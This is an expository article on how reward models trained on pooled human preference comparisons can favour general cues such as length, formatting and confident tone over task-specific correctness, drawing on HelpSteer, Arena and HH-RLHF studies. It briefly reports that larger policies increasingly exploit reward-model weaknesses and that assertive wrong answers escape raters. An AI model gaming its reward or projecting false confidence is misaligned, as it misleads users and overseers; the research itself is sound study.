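# General rater preferences and task-specific signal in human preference data

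## How comparisons from many tasks become one reward model

Each record in a human preference dataset contains a prompt given to a language model, two or more responses to it, and a mark for the response a rater preferred. Developers use these records to train language models on tasks with no single right output, such as giving advice, writing stories or explaining things. They usually start by training a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how well raters would like the response. They then adjust the language model, called the policy in this setting, so that its responses get higher numbers.

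One reward model normally serves every kind of request, and it is trained on a mix of comparisons from coding, science, translation and casual conversation. Raters reward some qualities on every task, such as clear writing, while others depend on the request, such as whether a bug fix works. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained on pooled comparisons mostly learns these general preferences or what makes an answer right for a particular task.

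### From a rater's choice to a score

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA combined several raters' judgments into one label. Three to five people independently compared two responses to the same prompt and scored the pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero on the scale. The team kept the three scores closest to one another and discarded the pair if those scores spanned more than two points. For example, if four raters answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the team would discard the pair because the closest three scores, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. For the remaining pairs, the team averaged the three scores and rounded the result. It left the 22 percent of pairs whose average rounded to zero out of training.

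Agreement among the raw verdicts was 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and filtering raised it to 0.878. The cleaned labels therefore describe pairs on which people readily agree, and the higher figure doesn't show how well raters would agree on an arbitrary pair.

The step from label to number rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the standard form. For a prompt x, responses A and B, and a reward r:

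P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means that raters choose A about 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

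The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point below. The loss depends only on this gap, so it falls as the gap widens in the chosen response's favor, whether the gap comes from a correct answer or from tidy headings.

Zhao also proves that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, because the amount cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A score is therefore only meaningful relative to other responses to the same prompt, and comparing scores across prompts tells us little. But a bonus that depends only on the response, such as half a point for a bulleted list, affects the comparison on every prompt where only one response has the list.

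### From the score to the policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely while a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs to favour the chosen response over the rejected one more than the starting model does. Best-of-n samples n responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing any weights.

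Zhao derives the policy that RLHF would reach if it worked perfectly. This policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales, where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5, a reward gap of one point multiplies the odds between two responses by about 7.4. A bonus that depends only on the response therefore shifts the odds by the same factor on every prompt, whether or not it suits the task. DPO substitutes this solution into the Bradley-Terry loss, so it uses the same labels and relies on the same assumption behind them.

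### How four domains become one training set

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the successor to HelpSteer2, is a good example of pooling because its mixture is public. It contains 40,476 comparisons of responses from 17 language models. Each domain had its own raters, and two domains had their own instructions.

| Domain | Pairs | Share | Requirement for raters | Added instruction |
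|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | None beyond the standard | None |
| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | Software engineering experience | Check comments and coding style |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% | Fluency in the language | Penalise answers in the wrong language |
| STEM | 4,918 | 12.2% | Degree in a relevant subject | None |

Raters' written reasons also differed by domain. Words linked to correctness appeared in 62.4 percent of the STEM justifications and 49.4 percent of the General ones. These counts miss reasons phrased in other words, so they are better for comparing domains than for measuring how often correctness decided a choice.

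Most of this structure disappears once the domains go into one training run. Each pair becomes a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with the same loss for every pair. Wang and colleagues weighted that loss by the strength of the preference, so a "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better", but added no term for the domain. A reward model can learn that comments matter in code and not in a poem only by connecting features of the response with the text of the prompt. Training may settle for a simpler rule that ignores the prompt, and the reasons involve both the loss and the data.

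Pooling had mixed effects in Wang and colleagues' experiments. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model ranks a correct response above a subtly wrong one, a model trained on all four domains scored 78.5 percent. Leaving out the Multilingual pairs gave 79.9 percent, and training on the Multilingual pairs alone gave 82.4 percent. They link the lower pooled score to differences in how much each domain's data reward style. But pooling helped on the coding part of JudgeBench, which also tests whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. A model trained only on Code pairs scored 54.8 percent there, while the fully pooled model scored 71.4 percent. They think the Code model probably did poorly because raters had instructions to weigh comments and style, while the benchmark measures only whether the program works.

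Released models pool data even more widely. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained one reward model on HelpSteer3 together with synthetic safety examples and a selection of public votes from the Arena website, where visitors compare two chatbots' answers to their own questions. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same blend.

### Human comparisons beside automatic checks in 2026

When a program can check an answer, by running tests on code or matching a numerical result, developers now prefer to base rewards on that check instead of on human preferences. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes dropping RLHF because every prompt in the reinforcement learning data had such a check. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), training on checkable rewards was the primary stage of reinforcement learning, and RLHF followed to improve instruction following and the quality of interaction.

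Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also put RLHF last of eight stages in Amazon's *Rufus-Air*, because they considered a judge of open-ended quality the reward most open to exploitation. They commissioned no new human annotation, but the RLHF stage still raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark from 38.6 to 53.0 percent. NVIDIA gave preferences a larger role in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). It trained the Super model with both kinds of reward together, using either a checking program or a reward model to score each sample, depending on the task. It also trained a specialist model mainly by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. When NVIDIA merged several specialists into the final model, this one guided 20 percent of the prompts in the first round and 30 percent in the second.

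DeepSeek went furthest in the other direction among developers that still train on tasks without a checkable answer. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it stopped using reward models that output only a score. Instead, the policy itself judged responses against written criteria, with only a small set of human annotations. It is hard to establish how typical any of these recipes is. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF and notes that they disclose little about the process.

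Human comparisons are now used mostly for requests where no program can confirm that the task was done. These are also the requests where it is hardest to tell a good answer from a pleasing manner. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's reward model judges responses by general helpfulness and quality unless someone supplies principles for the case. According to the same report, larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

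### General preferences, correctness and swamping

A preference that holds across tasks can track real quality, and clarity is the most obvious example. HelpSteer3's raters were instructed to generally favour the answer that is easier to understand, and a reward model that adds points for clarity on every prompt will rarely misjudge answers as a result.

Length and bulleted lists improve answers only on some tasks. A long walk-through helps someone installing unfamiliar software but wastes the time of someone who asked a yes-or-no question. Wang and colleagues told raters to ignore length in most cases when ranking responses, to penalise padding as irrelevance and missing information as incompleteness, and to lean towards the shorter response in a tie. They also told raters to treat a bulleted list as a failure to follow instructions if the user had asked for a table. A reward model that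 gives a fixed bonus for length or lists will misjudge answers to some prompts, even if the bonus is right on average.

A rater who cannot check an answer may prefer one that presents a guess as settled fact, even though the false confidence does not make the answer better for any task. HelpSteer3's guidelines favour a response that addresses the uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, but they are evidence only of what the designers wanted, not of how raters behaved. A bonus for false certainty can do more harm than a bonus for bold type, because it can mislead the user, while bold type may merely be irrelevant to quality on most prompts.

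People want correctness on every task, but a reader usually has to read the task to recognise it. The guidelines give the example of a user asking who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response names Spain but gives the wrong date and city for the final. The other names England but gets the date and city right. Raters should prefer the first response, despite its two errors against one, because the user asked for the winner. If the user had asked where the final took place, the same two responses should be ranked the other way, so no fixed score for each response could produce both rankings.

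*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tests the same point on long research reports. When people wrote one set of general criteria for all queries, those criteria predicted which of two reports humans preferred with accuracy close to chance. Criteria generated for each query did substantially better. The result covers only one type of task, and general criteria might distinguish between reports that differ more in quality.

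One can write the distinction into the reward itself:

r(x, y) = g(y) + s(x, y)

Here g is the task-general part, which depends only on the response y, and s is the task-specific part, which depends on how y fits the prompt x. Moving some of the score from one term to the other leaves the total unchanged, so the split needs a convention, and researchers choose different ones. g can still reflect the task to some extent, because many responses restate the question they answer.

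Swamping occurs when the general part outweighs the task-specific part in a comparison that should depend on the task. Suppose that in the football example the answer naming Spain leads by 1.0 on the task-specific part, while the answer naming England is better laid out and leads by 0.4 on the general part. The layout reduces the total gap to 0.6 in Spain's favour, which still gives the right answer a 65 percent chance of winning. If the general lead grows to 1.5, the total gap becomes −0.5, the right answer's chance falls to 38 percent, and best-of-n would return the answer naming England.

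By this definition, a large general part is not enough to prove swamping. If two responses do the task equally well, clarity should decide the ranking. If the better answer is also better presented, both parts favor it and the ranking is correct, but the pair cannot show which part the reward model relied on. Testing for swamping therefore requires pairs in which the two parts conflict. Errors on these pairs can arise in two ways. A rater may choose the polished wrong answer, which makes the label wrong. Even if every rater chooses correctly, the reward model may still learn to score polish, because the polished answer was also the right one in most of its training pairs.

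## Why a pooled training loss can favour general cues

A reward model can fit a set of correct labels and still make little use of the prompts. Substituting r(x, y) = g(y) + s(x, y) into the Bradley-Terry loss shows how:

loss = −log σ(Δg + Δs)

Δg is how much higher the chosen response scores than the rejected one on the task-general part, and Δs is the same difference on the task-specific part. Increasing either difference lowers the loss, so a model can improve on its training pairs without using the prompt.

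Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* and add that a given pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt, because there are vastly more possible responses than records in any dataset. If no response appeared twice, a large enough network could score every chosen response 5 and every rejected response −5, whatever the prompt, and its training loss would be almost zero. Records like the football example, with the same two answers under two questions, would rule this out, but preference datasets rarely contain them.

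There are also too few comparisons to estimate each response's score separately. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with the ranking of chatbots on Arena, where 130 models had 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a preference dataset, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores would take at least on the order of N log N. A reward model therefore has to predict scores from features that responses share, and its predictions depend on which of those features it learns to use.

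### Why training may find the general cue first

During training, 1 − σ(gap) sets how strongly each pair updates the reward model, where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's. This weight is 0.50 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3. If length and formatting alone produce that lead, the pair pushes the model to learn about the task only a tenth as strongly as it would at equal scores.

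Researchers studying image and text classifiers named this effect before anyone applied it to reward models. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In one experiment, brightness alone was enough to tell cat photographs from dog photographs, and the network failed to learn whiskers and body shapes, although every photograph still contained them. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows the effect with points on a plane. After the points were shifted slightly, the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the two classes, and the trained network did not use the vertical one.

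Pooling also gives general cues more training examples. STEM pairs make up about an eighth of HelpSteer3, so a cue that works in every domain has about eight times as many examples as one that works only in STEM. General cues are usually simpler too. A bulleted list looks much the same in any answer, while a valid derivation in chemistry looks different from one in statistics.

Starvation is weaker when the cue is often wrong. Pairs that the model misranks contribute more to the gradient, with a weight of 0.95 at a gap of −3, so when a cue has many exceptions, training keeps pushing the model to learn other cues. Human preference data are noisy enough that general cues probably delay task-specific learning more often than they prevent it.

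*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of an update also depends on the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. The update scales with this distance multiplied by the prediction error. Two programs that differ by one logical error lie close together, so the pair produces a weak update even if the model ranks it wrongly. Among the categories of the RewardBench benchmark, reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the weakest updates. Rescaling updates to offset the distance raised accuracy on that category by over 5 percent. Large distances can come from style, but they can also come from differences the rater should judge, such as that between a refusal and a harmful answer.

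### An example with ten tasks

Suppose a dataset pools ten tasks in equal shares. In every pair, a general cue such as length points to one of the two responses, and it matches the rater's choice 65 percent of the time on every task. Each task also has its own cue, such as whether code passes its tests, which matches the rater's choice in 80 percent of that task's pairs and 50 percent of all other pairs. The cues' errors are independent.

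The 65 percent figure is only slightly higher than measured rates. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which raters chose the longer response 56 to 63 percent of the time across open datasets.

A model that cannot condition on the task must give each cue one weight for all ten tasks. For a cue that is right with probability p, the best weight is close to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The general cue gets ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62. A task cue is right on 53 percent of all pairs, since it is informative on a tenth of them and right half the time on the rest, so it gets about 0.12.

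On a task's own pairs, the general cue and the task cue conflict 41 percent of the time. The probability that the task cue is right in a conflict is

(0.80 × 0.35) / (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65) ≈ 0.68

The model still follows the general cue when the two conflict, because that cue has a weight of 0.62 and the relevant cue has a weight of 0.12. The nine cues from other tasks point at random, and together they reverse this choice in about 9 percent of conflicts. A model that conditions on the task gives the relevant cue a weight of ln(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39, and follows it instead.

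| | Cannot condition on the task | Conditions on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of general cue | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Weight of the task's own cue | 0.12 | 1.39 |
| Correct when the two conflict | 35% | 68% |
| Correct on all pairs | 65% | 80% |
| Average loss | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The general cue has the same weight in both models, but it swamps the task cue in one because that model cannot connect the task cue to the task. Swamping therefore depends on whether a reward model learns to use the prompt. The last row also limits the additive argument. A model can reduce its loss without using the prompt, but using the prompt can reduce the loss further if the model learns the connection during training.

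More data would not help the model that cannot condition on the task, because its weights depend on percentages and would be the same with a million pairs. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove a related result for DPO. They divide features into core features, which determine the preference, and spurious features, which only correlate with it in the training data. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of features and that score gaps are small. With one feature of each kind, the weight of the spurious feature at the optimum is

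w_s = (2/β) × (M_cc μ_s − M_cs μ_c) / (M_cc M_ss − M_cs²)

Here μ_c and μ_s are the chosen response's average leads on the core and spurious features, M_cc and M_ss are the average squares of those leads, and M_cs is the average of their product. The spurious feature can gain weight because chosen responses have more of it on average, or because it varies together with the core feature. Both depend only on the distribution of the data, so more comparisons from the same source don't remove them (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, *Selective Tie Learning*, 2026).

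However, the two terms in the numerator cancel when raters follow the Bradley-Terry model on the core feature alone and the reward model represents that feature exactly. Length could then correlate strongly with quality and still get no weight. The theorem therefore matters most when raters rely on the cue, or when the model captures quality poorly, for example because it cannot distinguish between tasks.

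A model that knows the task may still not learn what makes an answer right. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) studied pairs in which a larger language model always supplied the chosen response and a smaller one the rejected response. If a stylistic feature appears in the larger model's responses with probability p₁ and in the smaller model's with probability p₂, guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability ½ + ½|p₁ − p₂|. The formula also holds within each domain.

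Suppose the larger model uses headings in 70 percent of its mathematics answers and the smaller model in 30 percent, and these figures are reversed for code. Headings then don't predict the label across the two domains combined, but they predict it 70 percent of the time within each domain. A model that infers the domain can exploit headings in both. In the notation above, this shortcut belongs to s(x, y), although it is unrelated to quality.

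When Curci and colleagues trained a small OLMo 2 model on such pairs, its average score on four benchmarks fell by 0.14 points. Training on the original data, which came from many models and an LLM judge, raised it by 4.80 points. Human labels do not depend mechanically on which model wrote a response, so the same shortcut is probably weaker in human data.

### The causal picture

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) represents the problem as a causal graph. The prompt and the two responses determine a contextual signal S, which is how much better one response meets the need in the prompt. The responses alone determine an artifact A, which covers length, formatting and stock phrases. S affects the rater's label, but whether A also affects it is an open question.

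Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary training data are not always enough to answer this question. They assume that S and A are perfectly correlated. A formula that predicts labels from S alone can then be rewritten to give A some of the weight without changing any prediction. Real correlations are weaker, but Liu and colleagues give two practical reasons why the difficulty remains. Both responses in a record address its prompt, so the data never include a polished response to the wrong question. It is also impossible to list every artifact, so they cannot all be held equal.

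Separating two qualities also requires examples of every combination of them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that complete answers often need elaboration, so few are both short and complete. Some combinations are likely to be especially rare if the raters' objective also influences which prompts people write. For example, if raters judge code for correctness and casual chat for warmth, few records show which quality should take priority within either kind of request.

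*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different graph, in which a response arises from the intention behind the prompt, W, and from artifacts, Z, that are independent of the prompt. This independence is doubtful, since a request for code produces code blocks and a request for a poem does not.

One study measured how well a response reflects W by trying to reconstruct the prompt from it. This score distinguished chosen from rejected responses at close to chance accuracy, which fits with both responses in a pair usually being on topic. The score could also mislead on safety prompts, where a proper refusal may look off-topic, so the study ignored it when it conflicted too strongly with the label. Being on topic is therefore only a small part of what makes an answer right for its task.

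Both research groups treat artifacts as something a reward model should ignore, and they built training methods on these graphs to reduce the influence of artifacts. But A, as Liu and colleagues define it, includes everything that depends on the responses alone, such as clear explanation or a contradiction between two paragraphs of the same answer. A reward model that ignored all of A would lose good general preferences along with the bad ones.

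### What happens when the task is hidden

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns if it cannot see part of the reason for a choice. They define hidden context as anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the model, such as a rater's income. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly selected pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks the options by a voting rule called the Borda count:

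BC(a) = the average, over all options b, of the probability that raters prefer a to b

Each of these probabilities is an average over the hidden context. The rule depends on how often an option wins, but not on how much the choice matters when it does.

This can produce a poor ranking when applied to tasks. Suppose that 70 percent of requests come from people installing software, who get one more unit of benefit from a long walk-through than from a short answer. The other 30 percent come from people who want a yes or no, and who get five fewer units from the walk-through. The walk-through wins 70 percent of comparisons, even though its average benefit relative to the short answer is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5, or −0.8. A model whose input leaves out the request would score the walk-through 0.85 above the short answer every time.

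The Borda count ranks options by average benefit if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

The prompt is one of the reward model's inputs and normally reveals the task, so the theorem applies to tasks only if the model ignores the prompt. In that case, the task becomes hidden context and a response's score reflects its average success across tasks.

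Some context can remain hidden even from a model that uses the prompt well. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this with HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. The records do not include the criterion used for each pair. The team trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

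| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness pairs | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling preserved most of the accuracy on helpfulness but lost much of the protection against jailbreaks. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that output a range of possible scores for each response, and used them to estimate how much of the variation in scores the visible text explains. The estimate was 0.89 for the helpfulness pairs and 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs, but only 0.53 for the two together. A model can partly infer the raters' criterion from a harmful request, so some of the pooled model's errors may come from poor use of the prompt rather than missing information.

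### Whether pretrained models already represent the task

Developers build reward models from pretrained language models, which can already tell a coding question from a request for a poem and often contain a good deal of information about what a correct answer looks like. This may weaken the arguments so far, which assume that a reward model has to learn the link between prompt and quality from preference data. If the network's internal representation already encodes whether a program solves the stated problem, the reward model may be able to use that cue as easily as length.

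Sun and colleagues give this view some theoretical support. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response together. They prove that a network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss comes to predict preference probabilities accurately as the data grow, provided training gets close enough to the best solution. The guaranteed rate of improvement slows sharply as the embedding gets longer, and embeddings in language models contain thousands of numbers. The proof therefore shows that the reward can be recovered in principle, but not that datasets of ordinary size are large enough.

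The Bradley-Terry formula does not limit r(x, y) to general or surface qualities. Any such limit has to come from the data, the network or the course of training. This counts against the claim in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) that Bradley-Terry reward models suit only qualities that matter everywhere and show on the surface, such as style and politeness.

Small pretrained models have failed to use the task in experiments designed to be difficult. Mao and colleagues took records from SHP, a public preference dataset, and copied half of them. In each copy, they reversed the label and added a sentence to the prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible response, so that the reversed label made sense. A reward model that conditioned on the prompt could have learned from both versions. Instead, a model built on Llama 3.2 1B developed a strong general preference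 for the originally rejected responses. It averaged 46.4 percent on RewardBench, compared with 52.0 percent for a model trained only on the original records.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues set up the data so that the chosen response was longer in 80 percent of pairs. The task-specific part of the reward gap grew during training, but the general part grew much faster on pairs where the longer response was chosen.

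Moya and colleagues describe a similar failure in a LessWrong post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*. They trained another 1B Llama model to choose hotels, using data in which features such as ratings correlated with irrelevant ones such as street numbers. The model performed poorly once they removed or reversed the correlation. It had presumably seen plenty of text about choosing hotels by rating during pretraining, but this did not prevent the failure. The cues in all three experiments were stronger or more artificial than usual, and the models were tiny by current standards. The results therefore show that pretraining can fail to help, but not how often.

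A more direct test is to keep two responses fixed and change the prompt. If the general part dominates, the reward gap between them will hardly change. A random replacement prompt makes both responses irrelevant, so it is a poor test of finer distinctions. *Poolwise* (2026) therefore compares random replacements with prompts of similar length, prompts close in wording or meaning, and prompts for related but different tasks. It also includes paraphrases of the original prompt to show how much scores change when only the wording does.

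The effect of removing the prompt altogether is harder to interpret. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that scores for worked solutions changed relatively little when the question was removed, but a solution often restates enough of the question to reveal the task.

The clearest evidence would come from pairs of prompts that reverse the correct ranking of the same two responses, as in the football example. To catch shortcuts like the headings in Curci and colleagues' analysis, researchers would also need response pairs within a single task where the worse response has the usual style of a good answer. If pretraining supplies the missing knowledge, larger models trained on the same comparisons should rank responses correctly more often in both tests.

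## What human raters reward across datasets and tasks

A reward model can learn to favor polished responses even from correct labels, and raters' choices are not always correct. Researchers have studied these choices by looking for what chosen responses in existing datasets have in common, and by adding errors to answers to see whether raters notice.

### Finding preferences without listing them first

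Most studies of preference data test qualities already suspected of influencing raters, such as length. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead extracted the qualities from the data. For each pair of responses, the researchers converted both into embeddings of 1,536 numbers and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents its input with a few active features, to reconstruct the differences in each dataset. Each autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active for any given pair.

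The team then gave a language model five pairs in which a feature was strongly active and had it describe how the responses differed, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, the team had a second language model apply it to 300 other pairs, and kept the feature only if these judgments correlated significantly with the feature's values.

Finally, the team estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices:

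P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count between the responses, and α is a constant. The weight β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice once length is accounted for. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in the predicted win rate, so +10 means a response with more of the feature is ten percentage points more likely to win at equal length. These correlations do not show that the feature caused the choice.

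The formula has no term for the prompt, so each feature has one weight for the whole dataset. A feature that helped on half the prompts and hurt equally on the other half would seem to have no effect.

The features seem to match the reasons raters give for their choices. In one dataset, some raters had explained their choices in writing, and 60 percent of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33 percent for randomly selected inactive features.

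### Preferences that hold and preferences that reverse

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including Arena and HH-RLHF. In PRISM, people discussed values and controversial topics with 21 language models, and in Community Alignment, raters in five countries chose among four responses. The other three were Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the mixture of preference data used to train the Tulu 3 models.

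Raters consistently preferred direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting across datasets. Direct, on-topic answers had a 36-point advantage in Community Alignment and a 31-point advantage on Reddit. In PRISM, an informative answer of several sentences had a 44-point advantage over a refusal or a brief acknowledgement. Headings, lists and bold type added 19 points on Arena, and writing in paragraphs instead of lists had a 48-point disadvantage in Community Alignment.

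Raters who reward on-topic answers across datasets and tasks are rewarding how well each response fits its task, which depends on the prompt. A reward model could learn to score formatting from the response alone.

The evidence on formatting is also less uniform than that on directness. None of the 24 features that passed the check in HH-RLHF concerns formatting, probably because responses in that dataset are usually formatted alike. Raters can only reveal preferences about things that vary between the responses they see. Movva and colleagues call these measurable preferences. Raters also disagree about formatting. Lists won easily in Community Alignment, but an estimated 18 percent of its raters preferred paragraphs.

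Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets. To compare them, the team had a language model apply the same descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasised harms raised it on Reddit but lowered it in Community Alignment. Arena voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM raters disliked it more than any other quality in the comparison.

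The conflict between datasets over refusals has the clearest consequences. Arena raters penalized refusals by 31 points, often because the other response complied with a request for toxic content. HH-RLHF raters penalized complying with violent or illegal requests by 14 points. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety section rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent, with no significant loss on other skills.

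A preference found in only one dataset does not necessarily depend on the task, because datasets also differ in their raters, instructions and sources of responses. For example, Reddit users may upvote a joke that a paid rater would mark down as a response to the same question. If developers pool the two datasets, the group of raters becomes hidden context unless the prompt reveals it.

A preference that seems general can also come from the particular prompts in a dataset. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability carried a 34-point penalty, although 75 percent of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. In the examples, people had asked for outfit ideas for a formal event or help building a website, and one response brought up the environment. This suggests that the raters were penalising irrelevance, a task-specific judgment. A reward model could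 nevertheless learn a fixed penalty for mentioning sustainability and apply it even when the user had asked about the subject.

Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that Findeis and colleagues published in 2025, has a language model propose principles that would explain individual choices, then groups and ranks the proposals. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method, using ten features from each on each of five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broader principles, such as answering directly and with specifics, and did not detect Arena voters' preference for Markdown formatting. The method used to describe raters' preferences therefore partly determines how general those preferences appear.

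### How much the response alone predicts

Movva and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the features predict raters' choices. The AUC is the probability that the model gives response A a higher chance of winning in a randomly chosen pair where raters preferred A than in one where they preferred B. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

The features averaged 0.672 across five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B. With about four features active per pair, they therefore achieved roughly two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The team also made predictions from the full embeddings, with and without the prompt.

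| Dataset | Features | Embeddings of responses | Embeddings with prompt | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.722 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.769 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.762 | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.789 |

Adding the prompt made almost no difference on average. Movva and colleagues suggest this is because responses often contain the important details of their prompts. For example, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" contains both the destination and the budget.

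The test's design may also explain the result. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting one embedding from the other removes much of what the prompt contributed. The predictor gives each direction in the embedding one weight for the whole dataset, so it cannot easily learn that lists improve itineraries but make poems worse, even if the embedding includes the prompt.

A later test in the same paper added interaction terms, which let the effect of a response's qualities vary with the prompt. The average AUC rose only from 0.717 to 0.726, but on HH-RLHF it rose from 0.647 to 0.674. The prompt therefore matters more in some datasets than in others, and simple embeddings may still miss much of its effect.

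The reward model's scores fit this pattern. On Arena, a reward model that could read the prompt barely outperformed embeddings of the responses alone. Either the prompt adds little information about these votes or a 3B model fails to use it. On HH-RLHF, the reward model did far better than the embeddings. Some of that advantage may come from reading the responses more closely, but Movva and colleagues think part of it may come from whether a response is correct for its prompt.

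All these figures describe subjective conversations. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate those labels and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Code and STEM make up about a third of the pairs in HelpSteer3. The analysis therefore leaves out much of the data where the task-specific part should be strongest, and its AUC figures don't measure how much the general part explains in a full training mixture.

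### Whether raters notice errors

A preference for correct answers only helps if raters can recognise them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. Crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, while a separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

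Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Factual errors may have had a small effect because people care little about facts, or because they seldom spot the errors.

A second experiment with 1,500 outputs supports the latter explanation. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. They then checked 300 outputs for factual errors and compared their findings with the crowdworkers' judgments.

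| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Authors found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the authors' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth in assertive ones. The authors' figures come from only about 60 outputs per instruction, and the authors acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Even so, the error rate crowdworkers reported fell as answers became more assertive, while the authors' estimate rose slightly.

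Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. This could mean that people like assertive answers, that good answers sound more assertive, or both. The error counts show a more specific problem. Confidence makes an answer seem correct, so even a rater who wants a correct answer can reward confidence.

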